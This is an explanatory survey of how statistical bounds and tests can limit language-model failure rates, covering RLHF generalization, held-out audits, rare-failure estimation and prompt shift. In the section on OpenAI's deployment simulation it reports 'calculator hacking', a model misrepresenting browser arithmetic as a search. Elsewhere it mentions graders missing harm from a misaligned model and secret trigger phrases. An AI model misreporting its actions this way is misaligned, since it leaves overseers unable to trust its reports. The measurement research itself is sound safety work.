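Developers usually save many checkpoints (copies of the model from different points in training) and keep the best one. Tang and colleagues show that choosing among M checkpoints adds ln M to the numerators, as in the union bound. For 100 checkpoints, this widens the sampling error by 38%. The checkpoints must be independent of the prompts used to compare them. If a developer compares them on the prompts they were trained on, ln M doesn't account for the full choice, because training has already used those prompts to select from far more than 100 possible models.

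Two other terms in the bound don't shrink as prompts are added. One comes from the clipping, and the other comes from errors in the reward model, magnified by a coverage coefficient that relates to changes of prompt distribution. These errors are differences between the learned reward and the reward people have in mind, which nobody observes directly. The bound is therefore more useful for deciding how to spend a budget than for certifying a particular model.

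### A rate without a number

Li and colleagues prove that, in their linear model of RLHF, the gap between the tuned model's average score and the best possible one shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/2), where n is the number of training prompts, ignoring logarithmic factors. Quadrupling the number of prompts therefore roughly halves the gap. The rate doesn't depend on the number of features.

The proof uses algorithmic stability rather than a count of candidates or bits. Tuning is stable if replacing any one training prompt barely changes the tuned model's score on any prompt. The model then can't depend much on the particular prompts it trained on, so its training score must be close to its average over all prompts of the same kind.

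Each assumption behind this result excludes something:

- The linear reward excludes cases where the value of one feature depends on another, unless a further feature represents the combination. Details about a chemical may be welcome in a question about safe storage and harmful in a request for poison.
- The training rewards must be the true ones, which excludes the reward-model errors that Tang and colleagues allow for.
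- Feature coverage, with a remainder that must shrink at least as fast as 1/n, excludes a rare type of request with features of its own, even though the conclusion is only about an average, in which such a request would hardly count.

The rate also applies to an exact optimum, which real training doesn't reach. For ordinary gradient ascent, Li and colleagues' result requires n² steps to obtain the same rate, where n is the number of prompts. That is 100 million steps for 10,000 prompts. Their result for the stochastic version, which is closer to what developers use, requires n⁴ steps. By comparison, Zhu and colleagues trained for 200 steps.

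The rate alone also doesn't give a usable bound, because it is multiplied by a constant that depends on how unevenly the training prompts cover the different feature directions. The simulations that support the rate used only 24 and 32 features. Li and colleagues warn that applying the guarantees to safety-critical uses without allowing for errors in the linear model could lead people to underestimate alignment failures.

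Researchers can compute stability instead of assuming it. In *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026) work out a range that must contain every set of weights that training could produce if someone swapped some of the training examples, then check how much the loss could vary across that range. They applied this to hate-speech classifiers, each a small trained layer on top of a language model with one or two billion parameters. Their bounds were orders of magnitude tighter than earlier ones with equally sound proofs. However, the main result limits the expected gap over all training sets the developer might have drawn, not the gap for the one model the developer has. The results also don't cover generated answers, because the classifiers output a label.

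### Bounds for safety

A model's accuracy on tasks such as mathematics problems is not evidence that it will refuse unsafe requests. The closest computed result for safety comes from Lamb and colleagues, published in November 2026. They adapted five guardrail models, which read a prompt and an answer and decide whether the answer is safe, and computed compression bounds on four benchmarks. Storing a separate scaling number for each layer added to the length of the compressed updates. Sharing one number across all layers shortened the smallest update to Llama-Guard-3-8B from 576 bits to 80. By the Hoeffding-type formula, with 10,000 labelled examples, this cuts the penalty from about 14 percentage points to 6.

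These bounds limit how often the judge is wrong about answers from one fixed generator, with its weights, system prompt and source of prompts all unchanged. They also limit the generator's failure rate indirectly. The judge either flags a harmful answer or gets it wrong, so the failure rate is at most the share of answers flagged plus the judge's error rate. But the limit obtained this way can never be lower than the limit on the judge's error. For example, a proved error rate of at most 5% for the judge isn't enough to show that the generator fails less than one time in a thousand.

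Zhu and colleagues' theorem could in principle cover the generator directly. It works for any bounded score that a fixed grader computes, so a developer could score harmless answers 1 and harmful ones 0. But a guarantee with a penalty of 10.9 points is tolerable for mathematics and useless when the failure rate should be below 0.1%.

Part of the problem is Hoeffding's inequality, which gives the same margin whether failures are common or rare. Lamb and colleagues use a sharper inequality, whose penalty shrinks in proportion to 1/n when the sample contains no failures. Suppose a developer samples one answer to each training prompt and finds none harmful. With an update of 7,726 bits, the developer would need about 5.4 million prompts to prove a failure rate of at most 0.1%. With 80 bits, about 72,000 would be enough, though an update that small might not be able to teach the model to refuse.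 The 3,000 clean answers to held-out prompts prove the same 0.1% limit, because the developer didn't use them to choose the model.

High-confidence versions of RLHF split the data. The method in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) uses one part to choose a candidate model and the other to compute an upper limit on its unsafe behaviour. If the candidate fails this check, the method may return no model at all.

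These limits all apply to averages, but the same mathematics can also limit the share of prompts whose failure rate is above some threshold. The developer replaces f(x) with 1 for those prompts and 0 for all others, and every formula still holds. The developer must then know each prompt's failure rate accurately, so one answer per prompt is no longer enough.

Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, built a related limit into training. While tuning a model on a new task, they constrained the share of safety examples on which the desired answer became much less probable than before, aiming for at most 5%. They applied the constraint to 5,000 training examples and tested the tuned model on 700 held-out harmful prompts. Half of the tuning data was deliberately harmful, and ordinary fine-tuning of Qwen-3.5-4B raised the share of harmful responses from 35% to between 55% and 64%,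 depending on the task. With the constraint, the share stayed between 34% and 36%. This is encouraging evidence that the effect carries over to new prompts, but it does not prove a limit. Even a proved limit of this kind would only compare the tuned model with the earlier one, which already gave harmful responses to about a third of the prompts.

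## What can a held-out test promise, and how rare a failure can it rule out?

Held-out prompts give a simpler and tighter bound than training prompts because they weren't used to set the model's weights. The model is fixed before the test, so the bound doesn't need a penalty for the length of the update and only has to account for chance variation in the test.

### Counting failures

Suppose the developer draws n prompts independently from P and samples one answer to each. Every answer is harmful with probability F(P), so the number of harmful answers follows the binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which dates from 1934, uses this distribution exactly. After k failures, its upper limit is the rate p that solves

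the sum over i from 0 to k of C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = α

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i answers out of n, and α is 0.05 for 95% confidence. The left side is the chance of k or fewer failures when the true failure rate is p. If the true rate were above the limit, k or fewer failures would occur less than 5% of the time.

With no failures, only (1 − p)ⁿ remains on the left, so the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Because −ln 0.05 is 2.996, this is very close to 3/n, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. For 3,000 answers with no failures, the exact limit is 0.0998%, while Hoeffding's inequality gives a looser limit of 2.2%. One failure would raise the exact limit to 0.16%, and five to 0.35%.

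Published limits can differ slightly for the same data. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) computes both a lower and an upper limit and splits the 5% chance of error equally between them. Its formula gives an upper limit of 0.123% for 3,000 clean answers.

| Clean answers | Upper limit on the failure rate (95%) | Failures this allows per hundred million requests |
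|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1,000,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% (one in a million) | 100 |

The last column gives the largest plausible number of failures given the test result, and the true number could be far smaller. It also counts only failures on requests from the tested source. If P consists of harmful requests and one message in a thousand is harmful, a product would have to handle a hundred billion messages to receive a hundred million harmful requests.

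Lowering the limit on the failure rate tenfold this way takes ten times as many prompts. Three million prompts are enough for a limit of one in a million only if no answer fails. With one failure, the developer would need 4.7 million.

### A test of 700,000 conversations

OpenAI has run tests approaching this size. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the last reply from each and had an unreleased model write a new one. They used the results to forecast how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour would occur after release. They also predicted that any new kind of misbehaviour would appear in at most 0.00286% of GPT-5.4's replies. To check this, they audited about 700,000 conversations from real use and found no new kind.

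For 700,000 clean answers, the rule of three would give a limit of 0.00043%, nearly seven times lower than Williams and colleagues' limit. Theirs is higher partly because they assumed that the audit would reliably detect a kind of misbehaviour only if it occurred at least ten times. They also allowed for as many as ten new kinds and divided the 5% chance of error among them. With both allowances, a kind of misbehaviour must be expected to occur 20 times in the sample, rather than 3, before the audit can rule it out. A new kind just under the limit could occur about 2,860 times in a hundred million replies.

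There is little evidence for the assumption about the audit. The one new misbehaviour it had to find in earlier models was "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser to do arithmetic but presents this as a search. The audit would have caught this misbehaviour before release, but the misbehaviour was fairly common.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the lowest failure rate that its simulations can detect in practice at about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a run of a million.

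These limits account only for random sampling error. Williams and colleagues forecast that GPT-5.4 would engage in calculator hacking in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2. They attribute most of this 21-fold error to differences between the simulation software and the real product, which a binomial interval doesn't allow for. Their median error across the models studied was much smaller, a factor of 1.5.

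### When 3,000 answers are worth less

The binomial calculation assumes that the prompts are independent. Suppose a developer writes 300 requests, each in ten wordings, and the model always complies with 0.5% of requests regardless of wording. There is a 22% chance that the 300 include none of the requests it complies with. All 3,000 answers would then be clean, although the failure rate is five times the 0.1% limit calculated from 3,000 trials. The safe course is to count 300 trials and report a limit of 1%.

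This may be too cautious if the model reacts differently to different wordings. A standard formula for the effective number of trials is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of rewordings per request and ρ is the correlation between the results for two rewordings of the same request. If ρ is 0.5, the 3,000 answers are worth about 545. But a clean test contains no failures from which to estimate ρ, so the developer would need other evidence to claim more than 300.

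The same problem can affect forecasts. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a model write 25 rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests. They split the 7,725 resulting prompts at random and used 30% to predict the worst failure rates among the rest. The predictions were accurate, but nearly every request had rewordings in both parts. The result therefore supports predictions about new wordings of familiar requests, but is much weaker evidence about new requests.

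Grading errors also weaken the limit. If a grader catches 80% of harmful answers, the rate of flagged answers is 0.8 · F(P), so 3,000 answers with no flags limit F(P) to 0.1% / 0.8, or 0.125%. But if the developer estimated the 80% by testing the grader on 100 harmful answers, the true catch rate could plausibly be as low as 71%. Allowing for uncertainty in both the flag rate and the catch rate, at 95% confidence overall, raises the limit to about 0.17%.

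Even this correction assumes that the grader misses the same share of failures in the test as it did among the 100 examples. The grader might catch every explicit recipe but miss every harmful answer written as a story. Angell and colleagues add that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could produce harm that the grader doesn't recognize. False alarms are also a problem when failures are rare. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand would produce about 3,000 false alarms in a test of three million, and people would have to check them all to find two or three real failures.

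Using the test to choose a model weakens the limit on the failure rate. If the developer compares 100 models on the same 3,000 prompts and releases one with no failures, the union bound raises the limit to 0.25%. A developer who retrains the model to fix failures found by the test needs new prompts for the next test.

### Many answers to one prompt

The same formulas apply to a single prompt x if the developer samples many answers to it. If 3,000 answers are all clean, f(x) is at most about 0.1%, but the interval's lower limit stays at zero until a failure appears. If the true rate is one in a million, there is only a 0.3% chance that 3,000 answers include a failure, so plain sampling can rarely prove that such a small risk exists.

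Angell and colleagues showed that testing only a few answers per request can miss many failures. They gave five open models 313 harmful requests and sampled 10,000 answers to each request. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once by greedy decoding, but it complied with 74.0% of them at least once in 10,000 sampled answers. The figures for Olmo-3-7B were 0.3% and 17.9%.

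The comparison somewhat overstates the effect, because the answers came from different sampling settings and another model graded them. At this scale, a grader that wrongly flagged just one refusal in 10,000 as harmful would do so at least once for 63% of requests. Olmo's much lower figure suggests that the grader was more accurate than that, at least on Olmo's answers.

Sampling 10,000 answers to every prompt is slow, so Angell and colleagues also used *importance sampling*, which draws answers from a more dangerous version of the model and corrects for the difference. They made this version by adding to the target model's internal activations a vector that pushes it towards compliance. They then weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. For example, an answer with probability 0.00001 originally and 0.02 after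 the change counts as 1/2,000 of a failure.

This gave good estimates of rates around one in 10,000 from 500 answers, where plain sampling would usually find no harmful answers. The estimate is correct on average if the altered model can produce every harmful answer that the original can. But any one run may miss a kind of harm that the alteration didn't make more likely, so the estimate has no proved limit.

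Nazeri and colleagues obtain a proved lower limit by searching the tree of possible answers, as BEAVER does, but their program also favours unfinished answers whose internal activations resemble those of harmful ones. The program counts an unfinished answer as soon as it becomes harmful, on the assumption that it stays harmful whatever follows. The limit holds even if the activations are a poor guide. It has no 95% confidence level because the program adds exact probabilities rather than estimating from a sample.

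One experiment tested Llama 3.2 3B on a request for the ingredients of an explosive. An answer counted as harmful if it contained any of three chemical names, and each method could generate 1,000 tokens in total. At temperature 1.0, with each token chosen from the ten most probable, plain sampling found no harmful answers and gave an interval of 0 to 5.2% for the failure rate. The tree search proved that the rate was at least 4.25 × 10⁻⁷, or about one in 2.4 million. For a similar request to Phi-4, the sampling interval was 0 to 26.4%, and the tree search proved a lower limit of 2.27 × 10⁻¹⁴.

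These lower limits prove that harmful answers are possible, which is useful for finding and fixing them, but they can't show that a model is safe. Llama's failure rate could still be anywhere between one in 2.4 million and one in twenty, and Phi-4's lower limit is far too small to matter in a hundred million requests.

A developer can combine limits for single prompts with a random draw of prompts. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a programming language for this. The tester describes a family of situations as a graph. The program then draws random parts of the graph and turns them into independent prompts, which avoids the problem with reworded requests, and computes a Clopper–Pearson interval from the number of successes. In one driving test, the image-reading model Qwen-VL gave unsafe responses with at least 90% probability when asked about right turns in the rain.

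Chaudhary and colleagues tested privacy by running BEAVER on prompts that Lumos drew, so that the result would cover all of a model's possible answers to each prompt, not just one sample. They found with 95% confidence that Qwen-3 (4B) had at least a 24% chance of revealing a private email address. Like any held-out result, that chance is an average over the distribution the tester wrote, which was deliberately adversarial here.

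### Why a test can't vouch for each prompt

Limits on an average and on a few named prompts still don't cover the particular prompt a user will type tomorrow. No test on sampled prompts can give a useful limit for that prompt without further assumptions.

Suppose a safe model refuses every harmful request, and a flawed copy is identical except on one prompt, x₀, where it always complies. If x₀ has a probability of one in a billion under P, a test of 3,000 prompts drawn from P has about a three-in-a-million chance of including it. If the test doesn't include x₀, both models give the same results.

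Suppose a rule computes an upper limit on f(x₀) from test results and is correct at least 95% of the time for every possible model. The only correct limit for the flawed copy is 100%, so the rule must give 100% in at least 95% of tests. The safe model produces the same results in almost every test, so the rule must give 100% for the safe model about as often. The limit therefore rules out nothing, and the same argument applies to every prompt too rare to appear in the test.

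A developer can make promises about groups of prompts if the groups are large enough to test. For example, it could name 100 topics in advance and promise that the average failure rate on each is at most 0.1%. To make all 100 promises at once with 95% confidence, it would need about 7,600 test answers per topic, or 760,000 in total, with no failures. Each topic would still contain a vast number of untested prompts, and the promise would again apply only to the average across the topic.

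Going further requires assuming some connection between prompts, for example that similar prompts have similar failure rates. That assumption may not hold. Angell and colleagues estimated that Phi-4's failure rate was about one in a million on a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but it was 19% on a rewording with nearly the same meaning.

### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Developers often need to know about failures much rarer than their tests can detect. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate that it takes ten million plain samples to measure a failure rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of one in a million. Several methods need far fewer samples, but each relies on an assumption about failures nobody has observed.

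Jones and colleagues extrapolate from the riskiest prompts in a test to the riskiest prompt in a much larger set. They convert each prompt's failure rate f(x) to a score, −ln(−ln f(x)), and fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above each. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, predicts a straight line if the scores have a Gumbel-type tail.

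If the line continues, every tenfold increase in the number of prompts divides −ln f by the same factor, where f is the failure rate of the worst prompt. Suppose f is typically one in a million among 100 prompts and one in 10,000 among 1,000 prompts. Then −ln f falls from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of 1.5. The forecast for f is therefore 0.2% among 10,000 prompts and 1.7% among 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested this by using 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst score among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 34% of them were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time. In most of these experiments, "failure" meant giving one particular harmful text, because its probability is quick to calculate. The method also assumes that the straight line continues well beyond the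 ten points that determine it. A few prompts that fail for a different reason, such as a secret trigger phrase, might not affect those ten points.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, use a different kind of extrapolation for failures on a single prompt. They reverse the change that safety tuning made to each token's log-probability, and continue past the original model until failures are common enough to count. The logarithm of the failure rate falls in roughly a straight line from there back towards the tuned model. They estimate the line's slope from the token probabilities of the failures they sampled, so they need to grade only one batch of answers.

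In the main example, Qwen3-8B completes a line of code that compares two secret passwords. An answer fails if it uses a plain comparison, which can leak information through its running time. Two thousand answers from the tuned model typically contain no failures, while 124 of 1,024 answers (12%) from the amplified model failed. The tuned model is 5.5 steps from the amplified one, where one step is the size of the original tuning change. For example, a slope of 1.7 per step would put the tuned model's failure rate at about one in 100,000, and a 10% error in the slope would change that rate by a factor of 2.5.

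For 37 of 41 targets, the estimate was within a factor of three of the direct measurement. The method assumes that the slope at the amplified end stays the same all the way down. Reichherzer and colleagues don't claim that it must, and in their example the line already fails slightly above the range they used.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested methods for estimating failure rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Their models had one to four layers, and a failure meant that a chosen token was the most probable output. Each method could run the model 65,536 times, and they checked its estimates against 4.3 billion random samples. One method splits the model's final activations into two uncorrelated parts, treats them as independent, and pairs every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 samples into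 4.3 billion artificial ones. A simpler method assumes that the gap between the chosen token's score and the highest score follows a bell curve, and it did barely better than always guessing the same number.

Importance sampling over prompts did best, and it assumes nothing about the shape of the tail. But it has to find prompts that cause the failure. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that for the rarest tokens it often finds none and returns an estimate of zero. They also explain that the pairing method tends to overestimate rare events because uncorrelated parts needn't be independent, and because real activations include extreme values that pairing can put into combinations the model would never produce.

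Their own method moves towards the failure in stages, keeping the activations closest to it and generating variations of them. It replaces the independence assumption with a fitted distribution of activations, so the accuracy of its estimates depends on that fit. It was more accurate than pairing on two of the three small models and about equal on the third. But when the scoring heavily penalized underestimates, pairing could score better because it tended to overestimate. A developer checking for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer errors in that direction.

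Kim and colleagues applied importance sampling to larger models, using school mathematics problems whose names and numbers can be changed. Failures were concentrated on certain values. For one problem, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's errors involved the fraction 2/7. Their program learns which values cause errors and tests those more often, which cut the number of answers needed by a factor of up to 156. This works because the probability of every problem is known, which lets the program correct for testing some problems more often. The program also needs some failures to learn from, and Kim and colleagues left out cases where the models failed too rarely.

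The prompts that people type have no known probabilities, so Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) define their own distribution in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. They draw random numbers and convert them into tokens from another model's vocabulary. They then search for bad behaviour in stages, as Parulekar and Liu do, but use only the model's prompts and answers. If each stage keeps the worst tenth, three stages reach behaviour with a probability of one in a thousand.

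Eshra and colleagues used as few as 200 answers to estimate how often models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 write excessively long responses. Length suits the method because it increases gradually, so each stage can move closer to the target. An abrupt switch from refusing to complying would provide less guidance. The estimates also changed substantially when the researchers used a different model's vocabulary to generate the prompts, and they warn against treating any of the estimates as failure rates in real use.

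## What is left of a guarantee when the prompts change?

A prompt shift is a difference between the prompts a developer used to establish a guarantee and the prompts the model receives in use. It can happen without any change to the model. A company may test a chatbot on requests from office workers and then find that most of its users are chemistry students. Attackers may discover a kind of request that works and send it thousands of times.

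Suppose the developer tested the model on prompts from a source P, and the prompts in use come from a different source Q. If the model, the temperature and the definition of a failure stay the same, the shift changes how often each prompt x appears but not its failure rate f(x). A limit on the average failure rate can then sometimes carry over from P to Q.

### Reweighting a test result

The density ratio of a prompt, w(x) = Q(x) / P(x), is the number of times more common it is in use than in the test. Multiplying each prompt's contribution to the test average by its density ratio gives the average in use:

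F(Q) = the sum of P(x) · w(x) · f(x) over all prompts x

This requires every prompt that can turn up in use to have had a positive probability in the test. If the ratio never exceeds w_max, no contribution can grow by more than that factor, so

F(Q) ≤ w_max · F(P)

Suppose questions about household chemicals made up 1% of the test but make up 50% of use, and the mix of prompts within this group and outside it has stayed the same. The density ratio is 0.5 / 0.01 = 50 for chemical questions and 0.5 / 0.99 ≈ 0.505 for everything else. A failure rate of 0.1% in the test can therefore rise to at most 5% in use.

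The failure rate rises to 5% if every failure in the test was on a chemical question, because the model then fails on 10% of those questions and they now make up half of all prompts. If every failure was on something else, the rate falls to about 0.05%. The same test result is therefore consistent with failure rates in use that differ by a factor of 99.

A test of 3,000 prompts with no failures wouldn't settle the matter, because only about 30 of the prompts would be chemical questions. Thirty answers without a failure put an upper limit of 9.5% on the failure rate for such questions, which still allows a failure rate of nearly 5% in use. Reweighting the individual results doesn't help, because there are no failures to give extra weight to.

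### The coverage coefficient

The largest density ratio can depend on a single prompt. Tang and colleagues use a kind of average instead, in a result about the reward model in RLHF. The reward model learns from one set of prompts, with answers from the reference model, and then scores the tuned model's answers to another set. The coverage coefficient measures how far apart these two distributions of prompt-and-answer pairs are:

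C = √( the average over training pairs of (probability in use / probability in training)² )

It equals 1 when the distributions match and grows as they separate. Tang and colleagues prove that the average error of the reward model in use is at most C times its root-mean-square error in training. They also show that C is at most the product of two factors:

- The prompt factor, C_prompt, is the square root of the average of w(x)² over the training prompts.
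- The policy factor, C_policy, compares the tuned model's answers with the reference model's. For each training prompt, it takes the square root of the average of (π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))² over the reference model's answers, and then it takes the largest of these values.

In the earlier RLHF example, tuning cut the harmful share of answers to prompt A from 20% to 0.46%, which gives a value of 1.11. A prompt on which the harmful share rose from 20% to 100% would give 2.24, and one such prompt, however rare, is enough to raise the policy factor to that value. If the prompt factor is also about 5.03, as it is for the chemical questions, a root-mean-square error of 0.05 in training could become an average error of 0.56 in use, on a scale from 0 to 1.

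Because this theorem limits errors in the reward, it doesn't directly limit the tuned model's failure rate. But the same mathematics gives a matching limit. The policy factor drops out, because the tuned model itself wrote the answers in the test. Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the reweighted sum gives

F(Q) ≤ √(average of w(x)² over P) · √(average of f(x)² over P)

A failure rate lies between 0 and 1, so its square is never larger than the rate itself. Therefore

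F(Q) ≤ C_prompt · √F(P)

For the chemical questions, the prompt factor is √(0.01 × 50² + 0.99 × 0.505²), or about 5.03. The square root of the tested rate, 0.1%, is about 3.2%, so the limit is about 5.03 × 3.2%, or 16%. This limit is valid but much looser than the 5% from the largest ratio. Most of the looseness comes from the square root. Even with no shift, the formula would give a limit of 3.2%.

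The prompt factor gives a tighter limit than the largest ratio when a tiny group of prompts grows enormously. If a kind of prompt rises from one in a million to 1% of use, the largest ratio is 10,000 and its limit is vacuous, while the prompt factor is about 10 and gives a limit of 32%. Assuming that the model fails on every prompt of this kind gives a still tighter limit on the overall failure rate, at most about 1.1%, because these prompts make up only 1% of use.

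If chemical questions had zero probability in the test, both formulas would divide by zero and the limits would be infinite. Nothing the developer learned from the test would carry over to those questions. The developer could only assume that all of them fail, so if they made up half of use, the upper limit on the overall failure rate would be 50.05%.

### The same questions in a new template

Some systems control errors by answering only when the model's uncertainty score is below a threshold, and abstaining otherwise. *Conformal risk control* is a way to choose that threshold. The developer collects calibration prompts with known correct answers, gives each one an uncertainty score, and tries a range of thresholds. The developer then picks the highest threshold that keeps the expected error below a chosen level.

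The method makes no assumption about how the model works, but it needs the calibration prompts and the new prompt to be *exchangeable*, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. Independent draws from one source meet this condition. When it holds, the new prompt is no different in kind from the calibration prompts, so the error rate measured on them is a fair estimate of the chance of an error on the new one. A prompt shift breaks the condition because the new prompts come from a different source.

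In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem and colleagues tested what happens when only the wording around a question changes. They calibrated a threshold for Qwen3-4B on multiple-choice science questions, using a Clopper–Pearson limit to keep the error rate among answered questions below 10%. Then they put the questions into two other templates, one written in formal academic language and one asking for step-by-step reasoning.

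| Template | Error with the old threshold | Share answered | Error after recalibration | Share answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 7.3% | 86.9% | 7.3% | 86.9% |
| Formal | 7.8% | 90.0% | 7.8% | 90.0% |
| Step-by-step | 20.3% | 67.4% | 6.7% | 36.0% |

With the step-by-step template, the error rate was twice the permitted level. The system abstained more often and still made more errors, so a given uncertainty score now corresponded to a higher chance of being wrong. Recalibrating on examples in the new template brought the error rate back below 10%, but the system then answered barely a third of the questions.

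A developer who monitored only the topics of the questions would have noticed nothing, because the topics hadn't changed. Density ratios wouldn't have helped either. Every full prompt in a new template had zero probability during calibration, so the limits are infinite for both the formal template and the step-by-step one. The developer would have needed graded answers to learn that one change was harmless and the other wasn't. This was one small model on one benchmark, but it shows that a guarantee can fail after an edit that many developers would consider routine.

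### What a remedy has to observe

Recalibration needs new labels, which record whether each answer was acceptable. Labels are usually the most expensive part of a test, so researchers have looked for remedies that need fewer of them. Each remedy requires the developer to know or assume something else instead.

| Remedy | What the developer needs to observe | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Reweight the old test | Labelled old prompts and unlabelled new ones | The old source covers the new prompts, and the developer can find their density ratios |
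| Give each group its own guarantee | The group of every prompt, with enough labelled prompts in each | The mix of prompts inside each group stays the same |
| Adjust the threshold during use | A grade for each answer soon after the model gives it | Some failures along the way are tolerable |
| Run a new test | Labelled prompts from the new source | The developer did not use them to choose the model |

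### Unlabelled prompts and unknown ratios

Unlabelled prompts are easy to get, since a product collects them whenever people use it. They show which kinds of prompt have become more common, which is what the developer needs for reweighting. But nobody can write out the probability of every prompt, so the developer has to estimate the density ratios.

Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, worked out when this is good enough for a system that must answer at least a given share of questions from the new source while keeping the share of wrong answers below a limit. A developer who knows the density ratios exactly needs only labelled old questions and unlabelled new ones to certify that the system meets both requirements, provided there are enough questions and the requirements aren't too close to the best the model can do.

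Liu and colleagues considered the requirement that a model answer at least half of the questions and get at most half of those answers wrong. If the developer knows only that the ratio never exceeds some number, such as 2, then for any number of samples there are situations where the model could meet this requirement by a clear margin, but every valid method fails to certify it at least half the time.

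Long prompts almost never repeat, so the developer can't tell whether the prompts that became more common were the ones likely to fail, even after seeing which old prompts failed and which new prompts arrived. The limit from the largest density ratio is still valid, but it is often too loose to support the guarantee the developer wants.

One way around this is to divide prompts into groups before looking at the data and assume that the density ratio is the same for every prompt in a group. The developer then estimates only one ratio per group. In 1,024 simulated settings, Liu and colleagues' method certified 583 when it had the exact ratios and 8 when it estimated them by group. Neither version issued a false certificate. A simpler method that ignored estimation error violated its guarantee significantly more often than allowed in 662 settings.

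Unlabelled prompts can't confirm the assumption about groups, and certificates can be false when it fails. In another simulation, Liu and colleagues broke this assumption by making the riskier prompts within each group more common. Their group-based method then issued false certificates, while the version with exact ratios remained valid. On real data, when the prompts changed from one collection of reading-comprehension questions to another based on news articles, the method certified nothing.

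Estimated ratios can also miss a change that the features used to estimate them don't capture. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) considers variables that a human reader could recognise in a text but a language model can't. If these variables also shift, adjusting only for what the model captures can make performance on the new source look better than it is. The paper derives a bound that allows for such hidden variables. With labels from the new source, one can work out how strong their effect was.

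Reweighting works best when the change is simple. *Available Guardrails* (2026) describes a system that sorts requests and should leave alone those that are out of scope. When out-of-scope requests rose to 30% of traffic, the precision of the old rule (the share of its accepted answers that were right) fell to 75.3%. Reweighting with the exact proportions raised it to 93.5%, but the system then handled only 45.5% of requests.

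The same paper also studied a shift in which the inputs stay the same but the correct outcomes change. For a chatbot, something similar happens when the company replaces the model or tightens its safety policy. Because the inputs haven't changed, every density ratio is 1 and reweighting has no effect. When 5% of outcomes had shifted, recalibrating with new labels restored precision to 91.3% but cut coverage by roughly half. At 10%, the recalibrated system abstained on everything. Monitoring detected a 2.5% shift within 2,000 checks only 11.3% of the time.

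### Guarantees for separate groups

A developer who can label prompts in advance may not need to know the density ratios. Suppose the model's failure rate is at most 0.1% on chemical questions and at most 0.1% on everything else. The overall rate is a weighted average of the two, so it is at most 0.1% whether chemical questions make up 1% or 99% of prompts.

Salem and colleagues tested this idea by calibrating on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard science questions, then raising the share of hard ones from a third to a half. The largest density ratio was only 1.5, but with a single threshold for all questions, the error rate still exceeded 10% in 47% of trials for Qwen3-4B and 32% for Llama-3.1-8B. With a separate threshold for each level of difficulty, neither model's error rate exceeded 10% in any of 500 trials. Gemma-3-4B's still did in 11% of trials, because its uncertainty scores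 separated right answers from wrong ones poorly.

These results could have been an artefact, since Salem and colleagues defined difficulty by the same uncertainty score that the threshold uses. When they defined difficulty by a different model's score, the single threshold failed in 31–39% of trials and the separate thresholds failed in 2–7%. The advantage of separate thresholds shrank for Qwen3-4B, but grew slightly for Llama-3.1-8B and greatly for Gemma-3-4B.

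Giving each group its own guarantee makes the system answer fewer questions. Salem and colleagues' full method, which certifies every group at once, reduced the share of questions that Qwen3-4B answered from 84.9% to 47.8%. On a harder benchmark with 57 subjects, the models they tested answered almost no questions.

A guarantee for each group also doesn't help if the requests within a group change, for example if chemical questions shift from cleaning products to explosives. The developer can guard against this by making the groups narrower, but will then need more labels, and may not think of the distinction that matters until someone exploits it.

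### Adjusting the threshold during use

Online methods don't try to predict the shift. They wait for the outcome of each answer and adjust. In the version studied by Opoku and Banahene, the software announces a limit on the risk of each answer before learning its true risk. A high limit serves as a warning and can trigger an abstention or a human review. If the true risk turns out to be above the limit, this counts as a violation, and the software makes its next limit more cautious. The rule is

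new level = old level + γ · (α − violation)

where α is the target share of violations, γ is the step size, and the violation is 1 or 0. The level is the share of violations that the software allows for when it sets its next limit.

Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *PromptShift-CRC*, apply an existing proof to show that after T prompts the actual share of violations differs from α by at most

(the larger of α and 1 − α, plus γ) / (T · γ)

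This holds for any sequence of prompts, including one that an attacker chooses. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, the difference is at most 9.1 percentage points after 1,000 prompts and 0.9 points after 10,000.

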